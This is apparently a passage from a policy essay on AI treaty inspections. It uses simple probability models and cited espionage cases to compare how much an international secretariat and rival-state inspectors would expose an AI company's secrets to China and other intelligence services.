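The secretariat could avoid some of this by telling the company and its government first. Software researchers often do the same, giving a manufacturer perhaps ninety days to repair a fault before they publish it. The inspectors could return after an agreed period and give the other government a pass if the company had fixed the problem, or a fail if it had not.

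China would then go on trusting an American company for up to ninety days while the secretariat knew that the company's weights were exposed. If inspectors found that somebody was already copying the weights, the other government would want to know at once, since the thief might be a criminal gang that planned to use the model. The treaty could require an immediate warning about a theft and allow the delay for everything else.

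This arrangement works only if the inspectors can keep a fault secret while the company repairs it. The United States could not hold Chinese officials to that, because their job would be to report their findings to Beijing. A secretariat could promise secrecy, unless its treaty contained MIRI's clause against withholding information from the two powers.

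## A worked comparison of the two exposures

Officials of a rival state will tell their government what they saw inside an AI company, because that is their job. A secretariat's inspectors will tell a rival government only if a foreign intelligence service recruits or pressures them. The calculation below shows how much this difference could protect the company. It uses illustrative numbers because nobody has measured how often such services recruit international inspectors.

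Suppose a secretariat uses twenty inspectors at an American company, and China wants to know what they learn. Let n be the number of inspectors and q the chance that any one of them reports to Chinese intelligence. Assume for now that each has the same chance, and that one inspector's choice doesn't affect another's. Each stays loyal with a chance of 1 − q, so all of them stay loyal with a chance of (1 − q)^n. The chance that China has at least one source is therefore:

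1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 1 per cent, China has an 18 per cent chance of having a source among the twenty. At 5 per cent the chance is 64 per cent, and at 20 per cent it is 99 per cent. If the inspectors were Chinese officials, it would be 100 per cent. China would also be certain to get at least the written findings under a treaty that sent everything to both powers, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would.

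These figures rise quickly with the size of the group, which should include anyone who reads the company's file, such as a records clerk.

| People with access | q = 1% | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 26% | 74% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 99% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | almost 100% |

If an AI secretariat had about a hundred inspectors, as the OPCW does, and let them all read every report, China would probably have a source among them even if each were 99 per cent reliable. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights prioritised reducing the number of people with access to sensitive systems. A secretariat could follow this advice by letting only six people see each company's file.

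### Choosing a value for q

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) uses a similar formula to work out how long a large conspiracy could stay secret. It uses three real scandals to estimate the chance of a leak: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis study and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The estimates range from about four in a million to about 2.5 in ten thousand per person per year. Even at the highest estimate, the chance of a leak among twenty people would be about one in 200 per year, which would make a secretariat look very safe.

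The leakers in Grimes's cases, however, were exposing wrongdoing, and no foreign service was paying or threatening them. He also chose assumptions that kept his estimates low, such as counting all 30,000 NSA employees as people who knew about PRISM. He could study only secrets that came out, and a successful spy's betrayal stays hidden. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider risk, warns that the best insiders may never be found, so organisations tend to underestimate how many they have.

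We therefore can't get a value for q from the public record. One per cent seems optimistic for a body that a major intelligence service badly wants to infiltrate. Twenty per cent is close to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's estimate for Soviet staff at the UN, but Moscow controlled its citizens there unusually tightly.

### How much more could a secretariat see?

A company might show a secretariat's inspectors more than it would show a rival's officials under escort. Suppose the secretariat's inspectors see r times as much. If exposure is the amount seen multiplied by the chance that it reaches China, the Chinese team's exposure is 1 and the secretariat's is r times the chance that it contains a Chinese source, so the secretariat exposes less to China only if r is below 1 divided by that chance.

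| Chance per inspector (q) | Chance of at least one source among 20 | Break-even r if a source can pass on all that the team saw | Break-even r if each inspector sees a separate twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 5.5 | 100 |
| 5% | 64% | 1.6 | 20 |
| 20% | 99% | 1.0 | 5 |

At 5 per cent, the secretariat loses its advantage once it sees about 1.6 times as much as the Chinese team would. In the last column, the secretariat is assumed to divide the work so that no two inspectors see the same things. A single recruit could then pass on only a twentieth of the total, and the secretariat could see far more before it became the riskier choice. Real inspectors talk to each other and write joint reports, so the true figure would lie between the last two columns.

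We can't get a value for r from history either. Chennery and colleagues found that international inspectors had wider access and national ones got closer looks, which could put r above or below 1. The design of the inspection probably matters more. Almost any secretariat would expose less than the whole-lab inspection that Choussat and Khoja propose, but it might easily expose more than a Chinese team that saw only a few declared records.

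Some inspections reveal so little that r hardly matters. Harack and colleagues think someone who walked through a data centre with only human senses would be very unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive. They would see the building's layout, the equipment and how it is connected, which is what an inspector of AI hardware goes to see. A check on developer security is riskier, because the layout and the connections are useful to a thief.

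### Other countries' spies

Other countries besides China would like a source on the team. If five other intelligence services each have a 2 per cent chance of recruiting any given inspector, each has a 33 per cent chance of recruiting at least one of the twenty. On average 1.7 of the five would succeed, and there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one would.

If only Chinese officials visited, this number would be zero in the model. That is a little too low, since Russia could recruit a Chinese official or hack the ministry that kept his reports, though China's security services would be watching their own inspectors.

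Other governments are also interested. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, lists Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors alongside China. In November 2026 American prosecutors charged a 25-year-old Russian with gathering information on employees of Palantir, a technology and defence company. According to Durns's opinion piece *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley* (2026), he allegedly followed employees home and tried to photograph their screens in coffee shops. The FBI reported finding a notebook with ten employees' addresses and an assessment of their strengths and weaknesses. An inspector could collect similar information during staff interviews.

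Whether this outweighs the protection against China depends on how much harm each extra spy would do. Let v be the harm from one other country's source as a fraction of the harm from China learning the same things. If both kinds of team see the same amount, the secretariat's total exposure is its chance of having a Chinese source plus 1.7 times v, and the Chinese team's is 1. At q = 1 per cent, the secretariat is safer if v is below about a half. That threshold falls to about a fifth at q = 5 per cent and to 1 per cent at q = 20 per cent.

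The middle case is the most plausible, because China would presumably try harder than a service with a 2 per cent chance per inspector. In that case, an American company that thought a Russian theft would hurt it a quarter as much as a Chinese one should narrowly prefer Chinese inspectors. A company worried almost entirely about China should prefer the secretariat.

### If China already has most of the secrets

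Choussat and Khoja argue that rivals can steal AI companies' secrets even without inspections. Harack and colleagues point out that the trade-off between transparency and security disappears in the extreme case where spies have already learned everything an inspection could reveal.

Some evidence suggests that China has learned a lot. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department, he took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI infrastructure for China's benefit. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reports that leading developers have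 acknowledged they can't yet defend against insiders who work with a state's intelligence service.

Suppose China already has 80 per cent of what an inspection would reveal. Chinese inspectors would then add an exposure of 0.2 instead of 1, and a secretariat at q = 5 per cent would add about 0.13 instead of 0.64. Both losses shrink by the same proportion, so the secretariat still loses its advantage at r = 1.6. China's prior knowledge makes any inspection less damaging, but it is not a reason to prefer either kind of inspector.

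Suppose instead that those five services have only 20 per cent of the secrets, because their spies are weaker. They still have a lot to gain from a source on the team, while the secretariat's protection against China is now worth much less. In the 5 per cent case, the secretariat is the safer choice only if v is below about a twentieth, instead of a fifth. So the claim that China steals everything anyway favours Chinese inspectors, provided that other countries steal less.

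Some companies may end up with defences of this kind. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls security that could withstand a superpower implausible, and proposes defending against well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders instead. A company with such defences might keep out many of the weaker intelligence services but not China. A secretariat could give one of those weaker services a way in that it couldn't have found on its own.

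### What could reverse the result

The assumption that inspectors decide independently is the weakest part of the model. If twenty inspectors have an average q of 5 per cent, the chance of at least one source could be anything from 5 per cent to 100 per cent. It would be 5 per cent if either all twenty were spies or none were, for example because a single lapse in vetting would let them all in. It would be 100 per cent if one inspector certainly worked for China and the other nineteen certainly didn't.

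The Soviet case at the UN was closer to the second, since every Soviet employee had to help the KGB when asked. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, Moscow also controlled agents from other countries whom the KGB had recruited. If two of the twenty inspectors were Chinese citizens under the same obligation, China would have its sources however loyal the other eighteen were, and the secretariat would lose all its advantage. If the host refused those two, and each of the others had a 1 per cent chance of being a source, the chance that China had at least one would fall to 17 per cent. The host's right to refuse inspectors could therefore matter more than anything the secretariat did to make the others more reliable.

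Leaks also differ in value. In the model, a team that sees twice as much is twice as dangerous, but a thief may need only one unguarded route to the weights. If every inspector learns of that route, seeing more adds little harm, and the secretariat keeps its advantage over Chinese officials even at a high r. But one route is also enough for Russia, which raises v. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a single compromised insider could take years of research within minutes. An inspector who can only take notes could not do that, unlike an employee logged in to a company's systems.

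A company that expects spies will also prepare better, and companies are getting used to expecting them. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and IANS says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have issued advice this year that ranges from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars. If employees were still relaxed enough around neutral inspectors to show a secretariat's team twice what they would show a Chinese one, the secretariat would be safer only if q were below 3.4 per cent. That difference could easily reverse the result in the middle case, unless the company applied the same rules to all inspectors.

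Finally, the model counts only what inspection gives away, so a useless inspectorate that leaked nothing and found nothing would score perfectly. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) also includes the chance of catching a cheat in its formal model of the transparency-security trade-off.

Inspections could also prevent thefts by finding weaknesses that the company then repairs. Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance each year of having its model weights stolen, and a thorough, honest inspection would cut that to 5 per cent. Suppose also that whatever China learns from inspectors adds 4 percentage points to the risk, and that each other intelligence service with a source among the inspectors adds 1.

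| | Risk after repairs | Added by China | Added by other services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 10% | – | – | 10% |
| Chinese inspectors who report every flaw | 5% | 4 | – | 9% |
| Chinese inspectors who report half the flaws | 7.5% | 4 | – | 11.5% |
| Secretariat, q = 5% | 5% | 2.6 | 1.7 | 9.2% |

On these invented figures, honest Chinese inspectors would protect the company about as well as a secretariat, and either would be better than no inspection. Chinese inspectors who kept half the flaws to themselves would leave it worse off than if nobody had come. A recruited inspector on a secretariat's team might also hide a flaw, but honest colleagues could still find and report it.
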